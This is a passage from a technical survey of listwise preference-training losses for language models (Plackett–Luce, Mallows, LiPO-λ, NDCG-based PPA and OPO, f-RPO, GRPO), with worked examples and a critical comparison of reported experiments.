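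Another approach is to model the groups of labellers separately. *MoPLEx* (Li and Wang, 2026) fits a mixture of Plackett–Luce models, one for each type of preference. On two datasets, this improved ranking accuracy by an average of 15.2% over methods that used a single Plackett–Luce model or a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. However, the groups can be impossible to identify if the number of groups exceeds half the list length, so even two groups may require lists of four items.

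AI systems that choose between options can also violate IIA. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested a commercial model that classifies text by giving each option a probability. They first offered it the correct label and its strongest rival, then added a paraphrase of the rival. Under IIA, the correct label's average probability on the harder cases should have fallen from 0.66 to about 0.49, but it fell only to 0.64. The paraphrase took most of its share from the original wording, as expected of a near-copy. Even an unrelated option shifted the odds by slightly more than the variation between repeated calls.

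That experiment concerned labels rather than the quality of responses, but AI judges can be checked in a similar way. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a test in which the judge ranks A, B and C, then ranks again with C replaced by another response, to see whether A and B change places.

### A model that uses only the order

In a Mallows-type model, the probability of a ranking falls with its distance from a central ranking:

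P(ranking) ∝ φ^d

Here d is the distance, and φ, a number between 0 and 1, is the dispersion. When φ is close to 0, nearly everyone gives the central ranking. When it is close to 1, all orders are almost equally likely.

The classic Mallows model measures the distance between two rankings by counting the pairs they put in opposite order, as Kendall's τ does. This makes it hard to calculate the probability that a particular response wins, because that requires adding up the probabilities of many rankings. Feng and Tang (2022), in *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices*, found a distance that gives a short formula for this probability. They developed it to learn customers' preferences and tested it on data about types of sushi.

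The reverse major index (RMJ) is a distance that compares only neighbours in the ranking. If the responses in positions i and i + 1 of a list of K are in the wrong order, it adds K − i. In a list of three, a mistake between the first two positions adds 2 and a mistake between the last two adds 1.

The probability that a labeller picks the response in position i of the central ranking is then

φ^(i−1) / (1 + φ + … + φ^(K−1))

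If φ is 0.5, A, B and C have probabilities of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. These numbers stay the same whether B is almost as good as A or almost as bad as C. In any pair, the better response wins with probability 1 / (1 + φ) = 0.67. The Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, gave A a probability of 0.73 against B and 0.88 against C.

The RMJ model does not satisfy IIA, since the odds of A against C are 2 to 1 when they are the only options but 4 to 1 when B is also in the list. The model still handles near-copies poorly. If the list contains only A and B, B wins with probability 0.33. Adding a near-copy of A that ranks just above B reduces this to 0.14, although few people who preferred B would switch to the copy. The error is smaller in the earlier Plackett–Luce example, where B's probability fell from 0.27 to 0.16.

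### The Mallows loss

Tang and Feng turn this model into a loss by letting the policy's implicit rewards determine the central ranking. Taking the negative logarithm of φ^d gives d × (−log φ), plus a constant that does not depend on the policy. The loss is therefore a weighted count of the policy's mistakes. With single-best feedback, it counts the responses that the policy scores above the winner. For the full ranking A, B, C, it is

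−log φ × (2 if B scores above A, plus 1 if C scores above B)

Because the formula compares only neighbours, it can penalise a policy more for swapping two correct answers than for putting a false answer first. A policy that orders the responses C, A, B puts the false answer first but makes only one mistake that the formula counts, so its penalty is 1. A policy that orders them B, A, C only swaps the two correct answers, yet its penalty is 2. The single-best version treats these two policies equally, since each scores one response above A.

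A count can't guide training by gradient descent, because a small change in the scores usually leaves it the same. Tang and Feng therefore replace each yes-or-no test with a logistic function. Instead of adding 2 whenever B scores above A, the smoothed loss adds 2σ(s(B) − s(A)). For top-k feedback, it is

−log φ × [ Σ (K − i) · σ(s(yᵢ₊₁) − s(yᵢ)) + Σ σ(s(yⱼ) − s(y_k)) ]

The first sum runs over i from 1 to k − 1, and the second over the unranked responses. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the full ranking of the sky responses, the bracket equals 2 × 0.27 + 0.27 = 0.81. The original count would be zero because the order is already correct, but the smoothed loss keeps pushing the scores apart, so the size of the differences now matters. The smoothed loss is also no longer the exact likelihood of the Mallows model, so it loses the statistical guarantee that comes with a correct likelihood.

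### Estimating the dispersion

The factor −log φ gives more weight to prompts on which people are likely to agree. It is 2.3 when φ is 0.1 and 0.11 when φ is 0.9. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed this weighting in *MallowsPO*, where they contrast a sum such as 1 + 1 with a question about the best American city to live in. They worked with pairs. One of their losses multiplies the difference in implicit rewards inside DPO's logistic function by −2 log φ. If this factor is 1 for every prompt, the loss is the same as DPO's.

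Datasets rarely contain enough repeated rankings to measure φ, so Chen and colleagues estimate it from the language model's uncertainty. They calculate the entropy of the model's next-token predictions along the responses and divide it by the maximum possible entropy. Tang and Feng extend the calculation from two responses to the whole list.

If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the maximum entropy is 11.5 per token. A prompt with an average entropy of 0.5 gets a weight of −log(0.5 / 11.5) = 3.1, almost twice the weight of 1.7 for a prompt with an average entropy of 2.

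Chen and colleagues found that the estimate matched the true dispersion in a synthetic example. The estimate could be misleading on real text, because entropy measures uncertainty about the next word rather than disagreement about quality. An explanation of why the sky is blue can be worded in many ways, so entropy could be high even if every labeller ranked the false answer last.

### How the two gradients differ

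The two losses differ most clearly in how they treat a pair in the wrong order. For a single pair, the size of the Plackett–Luce gradient with respect to the score gap is σ(s(loser) − s(winner)), which approaches 1 as the mistake gets worse. The size of the Mallows gradient is the slope of that sigmoid, σ(1 − σ), multiplied by −log φ. It is largest when the scores are equal and shrinks as they move apart, whether or not the pair is in the right order.

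| Winner's score minus loser's | Plackett–Luce push | Mallows push, before the factor −log φ |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When the policy strongly disagrees with a recorded order, the Plackett–Luce loss produces a large update to the policy, while the Mallows loss produces a very small one. The small update helps when the recorded order is wrong, and Tang and Feng suggest that this robustness may help explain their method's good results. But when the policy is wrong, its worst mistakes get almost no correction. Wu and colleagues prove that the Plackett–Luce loss is convex for policies whose scores are linear in their parameters, so every local minimum is also a global one. The smoothed Mallows loss lacks this guarantee because it flattens out for large mistakes.

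The Mallows loss also makes less use of a ranking at first. When all the scores are equal, each response below the top gets a push down from the neighbour above it and a slightly smaller push up from the responses below. The difference is always 0.25, so in a list of five the best response gets a push of +1 and each of the others gets −0.25, before multiplication by −log φ. The lower responses all get equal pushes for any k, so the first update is the same whether the labeller recorded one favourite or a full ranking.

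The lower positions begin to matter once the scores separate. Suppose there is top-two feedback on five responses, the best response's score is ahead by 2, and the other four scores are still equal. The second response then gets a push of +0.33, while the three unranked responses get −0.25 each. The Plackett–Luce loss instead raises the second response from the first step.

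## Losses that weight comparisons by rank and score

Another family of losses trains the policy to improve a measure of ranking quality taken from search engine research, whereas the Plackett–Luce and Mallows losses are based on theories of how people produce rankings. Liu and colleagues brought this measure to preference training by treating the prompt as a search query, the responses as documents, and the implicit rewards as the scores used to sort them.

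Most of these losses need a label for each response, a number from 0 to 1 that records how good it is. Suppose a reward model assigns labels of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 to the sky responses A, B and C, so the padded answer B scores nearly as high as A.

### Discounted cumulative gain

Sort the responses by the policy's implicit rewards, and write p(y) for the position of response y. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) adds up the value of the responses, counting each one for less the further down it appears:

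DCG = Σ G(y) / log₂(1 + p(y)), where G(y) = 2^label(y) − 1

G is the gain. The divisor discounts it by rank, so a gain is multiplied by 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. The gains of A, B and C are 0.87, 0.74 and 0.07, so the order A, B, C has the highest DCG, 0.87 + 0.47 + 0.04 = 1.37. Dividing an order's DCG by this maximum gives its normalised DCG (NDCG), which is 1 for the correct order.

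| Policy's order | NDCG | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B, A, C | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| A, C, B | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| B, C, A | 0.89 | −0.33 |
| C, A, B | 0.72 | −0.33 |
| C, B, A | 0.71 | −1.00 |

Swapping the two correct answers lowers NDCG by only 0.03, while putting the false answer first lowers it by at least 0.28. The Mallows loss for full rankings instead penalised the swap (B, A, C) more than an order with the false answer first (C, A, B). NDCG does not fall to zero for a reversed list, because every response contributes to the score wherever it appears.

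The logarithmic discount makes sense for a search engine because people read results from the top. It is harder to justify for a language model, which gives the user one response rather than a list. Getting the top of the ranking right still seems more important than sorting the bad answers, but nothing about text generation favours a logarithm over other discounts that decrease with rank.

Gradient descent also cannot optimise NDCG directly. Suppose B has an implicit reward of 1, A has 0.5, and C has 0. Raising A's reward to 0.6 or 0.9 leaves the order at B, A, C and NDCG at 0.97. When A's reward passes 1, NDCG jumps to 1. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it provides no signal to raise A's reward.

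### LiPO-λ

Liu and colleagues' solution, LiPO-λ, keeps DPO's loss for each pair and uses DCG only to decide how much the pair matters:

Σ Δ(i, j) · log(1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j)))), summed over pairs in which i has the higher label

Δ(i, j) = |G(i) − G(j)| · |1/log₂(1 + p(i)) − 1/log₂(1 + p(j))|

The weight Δ is the amount DCG would change if the two responses swapped places in the policy's ranking. It is large when the responses differ a lot in quality and when the swap would affect the top of the list. If every weight were 1, the loss would be the DPO loss on all the pairs.

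The positions come from the policy's current implicit rewards, not from the labels, so the weights change during training. The table gives the weights for the sky responses under three possible orders.

| Pair | Policy's order A, B, C | B, A, C | C, A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| A over C | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| B over C | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

When the policy has the right order, the pair B over C gets little weight because those responses are in second and third place. If the policy puts C first, the weight on that pair almost quadruples and exceeds the weight on A over C, since B is further from first place than A is. The pair A over B always gets little weight because the two responses are almost equally good. This weighting deals with the problem in the earlier combinatorial example, where a nearly equal pair received a larger update than a pair with a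 wide gap.

The rank discount becomes more uneven as lists grow. In a list of eight, swapping first and second place has about 21 times the weight of swapping seventh and eighth, given the same difference in gain.

The weights depend on sorting, but they stay constant until the order changes, so a training step can treat them as fixed and take the gradient of the logistic part alone. *RLPO* (2026), which trains a model to rank reviews, does this explicitly with a similar loss. The loss can jump when two responses change places, which makes its value a poor measure of progress.

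Liu and colleagues took the weights from two methods for training search engines, LambdaRank (2006) and LambdaLoss (2018). They cite evidence from search research that optimisation is smoother when the weights follow the model's current ranking than when they use fixed positions from the labels. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) uses the same loss to train a model on preferences across languages, because DPO's two-response format cannot combine several aims in one ranking.

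Researchers disagree about whether to call LiPO-λ listwise. *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) first classed its loss as pairwise, but the later version classes it as listwise. Liu and colleagues call it listwise because the weight on a pair depends on where the other responses rank. With only two responses, the positions are always first and second, so the loss becomes the DPO loss weighted in proportion to the pair's difference in gain.

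### The effect of label gaps

Liu and colleagues illustrate what the labels add with two lists of three responses, one labelled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the other 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The Plackett–Luce loss treats the lists identically because their labels give the same order.

In the first list, the gains of the top two responses are 0.986 and 0.414, a difference of 0.572. In the second, they are 0.424 and 0.414, a difference of 0.0098. LiPO-λ therefore gives the top pair about 58 times as much weight in the first list when the rank positions are the same. The ratio is about 42 for the bottom pair and 50 for the best response against the worst. The ratios differ because the gain function curves upwards, so the same difference in labels produces a larger difference in gain near the top of the scale.

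This weighting changes how much each prompt influences training, as well as each pair. The second list has almost no influence, even if the dataset contains thousands like it. That is sensible if the three responses really are about equally good, since their order may be little better than chance. MallowsPO's entropy-based weights serve a similar purpose.

Pairs with exactly equal labels drop out of the sum altogether, whereas the Plackett–Luce loss would train the policy on an arbitrary order.

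### Making the ranking measure differentiable

LiPO-λ uses DCG only for its weights. The alternative is to replace the sorting step with a smooth approximation and maximise NDCG directly.

The simplest approximation, ApproxNDCG, smooths the positions. A response's position is 1 plus the number of responses that score above it, so ApproxNDCG replaces each yes-or-no comparison with a logistic function:

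p(j) ≈ 1 + Σ σ(α(s(i) − s(j))), summed over the other responses i

A larger α brings the approximate positions closer to whole numbers. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled A's probability, left B's unchanged and halved C's. The implicit rewards are then 0.07, 0 and −0.07. With α = 25, the approximate positions are 1.18, 2 and 2.82. With α = 1, they are 1.95, 2 and 2.05, which barely distinguishes the responses.

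*Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* uses ApproxNDCG as one of its baselines. Its own method, PPA, keeps the positions exact and blurs which response occupies each one. To do this it relies on NeuralSort, a formula that turns a list of scores into a table of proportions. For K responses, the proportions in row i come from a softmax, which exponentiates a set of numbers and divides by their total:

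softmax over j of [ (K + 1 − 2i) · s(j) − Σ |s(j) − s(m)| ] / T

The inner sum runs over every response m in the list, and the temperature T sets the amount of blurring. The table below uses scores of 2, 1 and 0 and T = 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Second place | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Third place | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Column total | 0.95 | 1.11 | 0.95 |

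Each row sums to 1, apart from rounding, but the columns do not, so B would count for more than one response and A for less. PPA corrects this with Sinkhorn scaling, which repeatedly rescales the rows and columns until each sums to 1. First place then holds 75% of A, 23% of B and 1% of C. PPA multiplies the gains by these proportions, applies the usual rank discounts and divides by the best possible DCG. This gives 0.97 for the sky responses, and training minimises the negative of this value.

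Another way to blur the sort is to use a differentiable sorting network. An ordinary sorting network compares neighbours in a list in a fixed sequence and swaps any pair that is in the wrong order. The differentiable version makes partial swaps instead. If B is first and A is second but scores 1 higher, a logistic swap moves 73% of A into first place and leaves 27% of B there. Multiplying the tables for all the partial swaps gives one table of proportions, and the rest of the calculation is the same as in PPA. Every partial swap preserves the row and column totals, so this method needs no Sinkhorn scaling.

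*Permutative Preference Alignment* reports that the trained models tended to get worse as the approximation to NDCG became more accurate. As T falls, PPA's measure approaches true NDCG and acquires the same flat stretches, with sharp spikes in the gradient between them. The best results came with T = 1, which makes the approximation very blurred at the scale of typical implicit rewards. With the rewards of 0.07, 0 and −0.07 from the earlier example, NeuralSort gives A a 37% share of first place, hardly more than a third. Three other rank discounts (1/p, 1/√p and 1/p²) gave slightly lower win rates than the logarithmic discount.

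### What the approximations guarantee

One argument for PPA is that a low DPO loss does not guarantee the correct order. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, and their scores are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6. The average loss over the three pairs is 0.66, below the 0.69 of an untrained policy, even though B and C are the wrong way round. An NDCG of 1 guarantees the correct order if no two labels are equal.

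But training maximises the approximation, which has no such guarantee. In the ApproxNDCG example with α = 25, the policy has the correct order with small gaps and scores 0.93, while one that orders the responses B, A, C with large gaps scores 0.97.

The paper also offers a proof that NDCG training corrects more wrongly ordered pairs than DPO does. The proof assumes that NDCG training produces small but consistent differences in score, which make the better response more likely to score higher than it would be under DPO. This is close to assuming the conclusion, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

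At the first training step, every implicit reward is zero, and both approximations push each response up or down in proportion to its gain minus the average gain in the list. LiPO-λ does the same on average if the software breaks ties at random. For the sky responses, the pushes are in the ratio +0.31, +0.18 and −0.49.

If B were a poor answer with a label of 0.2, the pushes would be in the ratio +0.50, −0.21 and −0.29. The Plackett–Luce loss gives pushes of +0.67, +0.17 and −0.83 in both cases, so it raises B even when B is nearly as bad as C. The extra weight on the top of the ranking appears only after the scores have separated.

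### Contrasting higher and lower ranks

Haldar and colleagues weight responses by rank but do not use scores. Their loss, f-RPO, compares two probability distributions, one made mostly of higher-ranked responses and the other mostly of lower-ranked ones.

Picking a rank i from 1 to K − 1 with probability proportional to K − i gives a response from the higher distribution. Then picking a lower rank j with probability proportional to j − i gives a response from the lower distribution. The first rule favours responses that beat many others, and the second favours comparisons between distant ranks.

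For the sky responses, the higher distribution is therefore two thirds A and one third B, and the lower is 22% B and 78% C. B appears in both because it beats C and loses to A. The next table gives the shares for a list of five.

| Rank | Share of higher distribution | Share of lower distribution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.04 | +0.26 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.13 | +0.07 |
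| 4 | 0.10 | 0.29 | −0.19 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.54 | −0.54 |

Training uses the implicit reward as a detector that tries to tell the two distributions apart. An f-divergence is a measure of how different two distributions are, and each choice of divergence gives a different loss. Write h(y) and l(y) for a response's shares of the higher and lower distributions. The two versions that did best in Haldar and colleagues' tests are

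total variation: ½ Σ (l(y) − h(y)) · σ(s(y))

reverse KL: Σ [ h(y) · exp(−s(y)) + l(y) · s(y) ]

Unlike DPO and the Plackett–Luce loss, f-RPO depends on each implicit reward separately, so neither version reduces to the DPO loss when there are two responses. In the sky example, A's term improves only if A's probability rises, no matter how far the probabilities of B and C fall.

The total variation loss almost stops pushing a response once its implicit reward is far from zero in either direction, for the same reason that the smoothed Mallows loss does, but the reverse KL loss keeps pushing. If the policy gives A an implicit reward of −4, the upward push on A is 36 under reverse KL and 0.006 under total variation. An error at the top of a recorded ranking could therefore do much more damage under reverse KL.

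The two versions also treat the middle of the list differently. Under reverse KL, B's upward and downward pushes balance when its implicit reward is log(0.33/0.22) = 0.41, which leaves B between A and C. Nothing balances the downward push on C, so its implicit reward keeps falling as long as training continues. Haldar and colleagues' theory avoids this by averaging over many random lists, in which any response could appear at any rank, but a dataset with one list per prompt lacks this variety.

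Under total variation, only the sign of each difference in the table determines where the loss is lowest. The minimum is reached when the implicit rewards of the first three responses are as high as possible and those of the last two are as low as possible, so the loss separates the two groups without ordering the responses within them. In practice, training stops well before that point, and the larger weights at the ends of the list spread the scores out.

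Haldar and colleagues prove that the best implicit rewards never contradict the true order if the ratio of higher share to lower share doesn't rise down the list. The ratios for ranks 2, 3 and 4 in the table are 7.5, 1.5 and 0.35, so their weights meet this condition. The theorem allows ties, so total variation can satisfy it while giving the top three responses equal scores. The theorem also assumes the recorded rankings are correct, and their experiments used only lists with clear gaps between neighbouring scores.

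### Group-relative policy optimisation

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, also works with several responses to one prompt. It samples a group of responses from the current policy and scores each one with a reward. It then turns each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

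GRPO makes a response with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. It calculates these advantages without sorting the responses. If sky responses A, B and C have rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, their advantages are +0.84, +0.56 and −1.40. If B's reward is 0.2 instead, they are +1.40, −0.56 and −0.84. The advantages therefore depend on whether B's reward is closer to A's or to C's, much as in the first step of the NDCG losses.

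However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the overall size of the gaps. Rewards of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 give advantages of about +1.2, 0 and −1.2, and so do rewards of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. GRPO therefore treats these two lists the same, as the Plackett–Luce loss does, while LiPO-λ weights them differently. If the small differences in the second list are noise in the reward model, GRPO amplifies them.

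The other main difference is where the responses come from. GRPO generates new ones throughout training, so it can correct mistakes that the policy has only recently started to make. Liu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of lists sampled before preference training began, which takes less compute but covers only what the model wrote at that point. The two approaches can share ideas, as in Haldar and colleagues' f-GRPO, a variant that treats responses with positive advantages as the higher distribution and the rest as the lower one.

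### What score values assume

Doubling every reward-model score leaves the results of the Plackett–Luce loss and f-RPO unchanged, because the order stays the same, but it generally changes those of LiPO-λ and PPA. Using LiPO-λ or PPA assumes that a given score difference means the same thing for every prompt, and that its size reflects how much better one response really is.

Liu and colleagues' labels are average probabilities of winning against the responses in the list, so they depend on the accuracy of the reward model's probabilities. Suppose people prefer A to B 55% of the time. In a list of two, counting each response's comparison with itself as one half, the labels should be 0.525 for A and 0.475 for B. If the reward model is overconfident and gives A a 90% chance, the labels become 0.70 and 0.30, and the pair gets eight times too much weight. The order is correct in both cases, so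 a test of how often the model picks the preferred response would not reveal the problem. Liu and colleagues' reward models predicted about 73% of human choices between summaries and 70% of those between chatbot answers, but these figures don't show whether responses given a 90% chance of winning are preferred about 90% of the time.

The labels are also relative to the list. Eight excellent answers of equal quality all get a label of 0.5, and so do eight equally terrible ones. LiPO-λ would give little weight to comparisons within either list, although a policy that wrote eight terrible answers has more room to improve.

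Scores from other reward models need to be converted before they can serve as labels. The middle 90% of the scores in Haldar and colleagues' dataset ran from about −5 to 36, and a label of 36 would give a gain of nearly 69 billion. Rescaling each list so that its worst response has a label of 0 and its best has 1 would avoid such large gains, but it would also turn both of Liu and colleagues' example lists into 1, 0.5 and 0, removing the difference that LiPO-λ is meant to use. Using the same conversion for the whole dataset preserves that difference if the reward model's scores are comparable between prompts.

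When people provide only a ranking, the labels have to come from the ranks. For OpenAssistant's lists of three, Liu and colleagues assumed that each response always beats the ones below it, which gives labels of 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17 for every prompt. In the sky example, this would put B halfway between A and the false answer C. The loss still gives more weight to the top of the ranking, but the labels no longer show which differences in quality are large.

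The evidence on how much the score values matter is mixed. Liu and colleagues got worse results when they set every difference in gain to the same constant, which suggests that the gaps between the reward model's scores contained useful information. *Permutative Preference Alignment* found little change when it replaced the gain 2^label − 1 with the label itself, and concluded that the order is what matters. That was a weak test, because the two gains never differ by more than 0.09 when labels lie between 0 and 1, and an overconfident reward model can distort the gaps far more than that.

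## What experiments show when lists replace pairs

Listwise training can differ from ordinary DPO in its loss, the number of responses it uses for each prompt, or both. Many experiments that favour lists change both. Experiments that test these changes separately suggest that replacing DPO on all the pairs with the Plackett–Luce loss makes little difference, and that a few other listwise losses do somewhat better. Using more of the ranked responses to each prompt often matters more than the choice of loss.

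### Seven losses on the same lists

Liu and colleagues compared seven losses on identical lists. Their policy, T5-large, is a language model with 770 million parameters. It wrote eight responses to each prompt, and a reward model with 11 billion parameters labelled them. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying in conversations with an assistant. The pairwise losses trained on every pair in a list, so DPO received as much information about order as the Plackett–Luce loss.

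The table gives win rates against the reference responses in the datasets. One judge was the reward model that had labelled the lists, and the other was PaLM 2, a separate Google model.

| Loss | Summaries, reward model | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 88.5% | 67.1% | 91.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett–Luce | 88.3% | 67.1% | 90.6% | 43.3% |
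| LiPO-λ | 90.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% | 47.9% |

Each figure has a 95% margin of 0.6 to 1.2 points, and the margin on a difference between two figures is about 1.4 times as large. Plackett–Luce therefore did no better than DPO in any column, and PaLM 2 rated it slightly worse on dialogue. LiPO-λ clearly beat DPO in three of the four columns, but its 1.2-point lead on summaries judged by PaLM 2 is within the margin of about 1.6. These margins come from resampling the test results, so they don't measure how much the figures would change if the researchers retrained the models.

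When Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with an 11-billion-parameter policy, LiPO-λ again came first on both tasks with both judges. With PaLM 2 as the judge, it led DPO by 1.4 points on summaries, slightly more than the margin, and by 1.0 on dialogue, slightly less.

Training on the whole list did not guarantee a good result. With another listwise loss, which trains the policy's softmax over the list to match the labels, the policy won only 75.4% of summary comparisons according to the reward model, far behind DPO. Policies trained with two losses that fitted each response's label separately won 49% and 64%.

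LiPO-λ also has an advantage unrelated to lists, because it uses the reward model's score values while DPO and Plackett–Luce use only the order. One of Liu and colleagues' tests helps separate the two effects. They kept the score gaps in the weights but gave every pair the same rank discount, which leaves a pairwise loss that gives more weight to pairs with wide gaps. This version did worse than the full LiPO-λ loss on both tasks, so the rank positions seem to help too.

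Human raters also preferred LiPO-λ. Three raters saw each set of three responses, one from each policy. Each rater scored the responses from 1 to 5 and picked the best, and the majority choice counted.

| Test | DPO on all pairs | Plackett–Luce | LiPO-λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, small policy | 19% (3.63) | 16% (3.67) | 40% (3.80) |
| Dialogue, small policy | 20% (3.66) | 20% (3.66) | 27% (3.72) |
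| Summaries, 11-billion policy | 25% (3.86) | 19% (3.81) | 27% (3.90) |

The percentages are the shares of sets in which each policy's response was the favourite, with average scores in brackets. The remaining sets had no single favourite. Picking a favourite magnifies small differences. On summaries from the small policy, LiPO-λ won twice as often as DPO, but its average score was only 0.17 higher. With the larger policy, the two were almost level. The human results matter because the raters had no connection to the reward model, but they have no margins of error.

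The evidence from human-ranked lists is much thinner. Liu and colleagues trained on about 2,600 OpenAssistant prompts with three ranked responses each. LiPO-λ then won 27.1% of comparisons with the best-ranked response, against 25.5% for DPO and 23.5% for Plackett–Luce. The test had 155 prompts, so LiPO-λ's lead over DPO was two and a half prompts, with a tie counted as half a win.

### One pair or many

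Liu and colleagues found that DPO worked better when given every pair in the list than when given a single sampled pair. Zhao and colleagues measured the size of this effect. They collected eight responses to each prompt, labelled them with the reward model ArmoRM, and trained Mistral-7B on the same lists in several ways. Their own loss, OPO, maximises the same smoothed version of NDCG that PPA does. The table shows win rates against the model before preference training. The first column is for AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, and the second is an average over four tests.

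| Training | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 74.8% | 67.4% |
| DPO, best against each of the others | 86.7% | 79.2% |
| DPO, all pairs | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Plackett–Luce | 83.5% | 79.4% |
| LiPO-λ | 86.1% | 80.7% |
| OPO | 87.5% | 80.9% |

Training on all the pairs instead of one raised the average by 10.9 points, with no listwise loss function. Switching from all pairs to Plackett–Luce then added 1.1 points, and switching to OPO added 2.6. This matches the earlier calculation for equally good responses.

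Listwise losses show even less gain over the strongest simple baseline. On AlpacaEval, OPO scored only 0.9 points higher than DPO trained on pairs that match the best response with each of the others. Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error, but with 805 prompts the standard error of such a difference is about 1.7 points, so chance could explain this lead. OPO's 4.8-point lead over DPO trained on all pairs is harder to explain by chance.

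The pattern was weaker with a much smaller model, Qwen2-0.5B. On AlpacaEval, DPO scored 58.0% with one pair and 57.2% with all pairs, Plackett–Luce scored 57.1%, and OPO scored 61.6%. Extra pairs alone did not improve the AlpacaEval score, although the policy trained on all pairs did better than the single-pair policy when judged by two reward models.

Tang and Feng got a very different result when they gave DPO more pairs. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on lists of five responses. One version of DPO used the best and worst responses. Another used the seven pairs that a top-two ranking implies, in which the best response beats the other four and the second-best beats the remaining three.

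| Loss | Data from each list | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | best and worst | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 1.5 |
| DPO | seven pairs | 33.0% | 38.5% | 29.6% | 11.5 |
| Plackett–Luce | top two of five | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% | 3.5 |
| Mallows | best and worst | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% | 1.5 |
| Mallows | top two of five | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% | 3.5 |

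On the length-controlled measure, DPO with seven pairs did 8 points worse than DPO with one. Training also took almost eight times as long, roughly in line with the number of pairs, so Tang and Feng probably treated each pair as a separate training example. If so, one pass over the data would train the policy on the best response four times. InstructGPT's reward model at first overfitted in this way. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the loss averages over the pairs in each list, and the extra pairs helped. The poor result may therefore come from how Tang and Feng used the extra pairs rather than from the pairs themselves.

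The comparison between the Mallows top-two loss and ordinary DPO also overstates what lists contribute. The raw win rate rose 12.8 points, from 40.2% with DPO to 53.0% with the top-two loss, but the Mallows loss reached 48.7% with the same single pair that DPO used. About two thirds of the increase therefore came from changing the pairwise loss. Moving to a top-two ranking of five responses added the other 4.3 points, with a standard error of about 2.4.

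Some studies change still more at once. *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024) reports that its method beats existing ones. The method approximates NDCG with a differentiable sorting network, but it also replaces the implicit reward with the average log-probability per token plus a margin that depends on rank. A lead over DPO could therefore come from the new score as well as from the listwise loss.

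### DPO and Plackett–Luce at equal steps

Haldar and colleagues trained with both losses for the same number of updates. Each update used either 16 lists of five responses or 160 pairs, which is the number of pairs in 16 such lists. Training with each loss took one pass through 1,675 prompts whose rankings had clear gaps between neighbouring responses. The table gives Spearman's correlation between the trained policy's ranking of test responses and the reward model's, averaged over five training runs.

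| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| DPO | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
| Plackett–Luce | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.483 |

Plackett–Luce outperformed DPO on all three models. The difference is about six standard errors for the smallest and largest models, but less than one standard error for the mid-sized model. These standard errors come from repeated training, so they are better evidence than margins of error based only on the test prompts. However, all the differences are tiny, at most 0.013. All the losses used the same learning rate and β, and a different setting might have suited DPO better.

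The f-RPO losses gained much more, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that the choice of listwise loss matters more than whether the loss is listwise. But the correlations for the two smaller models stayed low. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the reverse KL version ordered 56.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

The two methods trained for the same number of steps but used different amounts of computation. If the software processes each pair separately, 160 pairs involve 320 responses, four times as many as the 80 in 16 lists of five. Plackett–Luce therefore did slightly better with less computation. But pairwise training can also process each response once and then form all the pairs, as InstructGPT's reward model did, so most of the saving does not require a listwise loss.

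The models that ranked responses more accurately did not always write better ones. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the reverse KL version of f-RPO ranked responses more accurately than the total variation version, but its answers beat the untrained model's 70% of the time, compared with 81% for the total variation version. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the total variation version had the highest correlation but picked the best of the five responses 28.4% of the time, slightly less often than the untrained model (29.3%). This fits the total variation loss, which tends to separate good responses from bad ones without ordering the good ones.

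Part of the mismatch may come from how Haldar and colleagues measured ranking. They sorted responses by the policy's average log-probability per token, but DPO and Plackett–Luce train differences in implicit reward. The two measures can rank the same responses differently.

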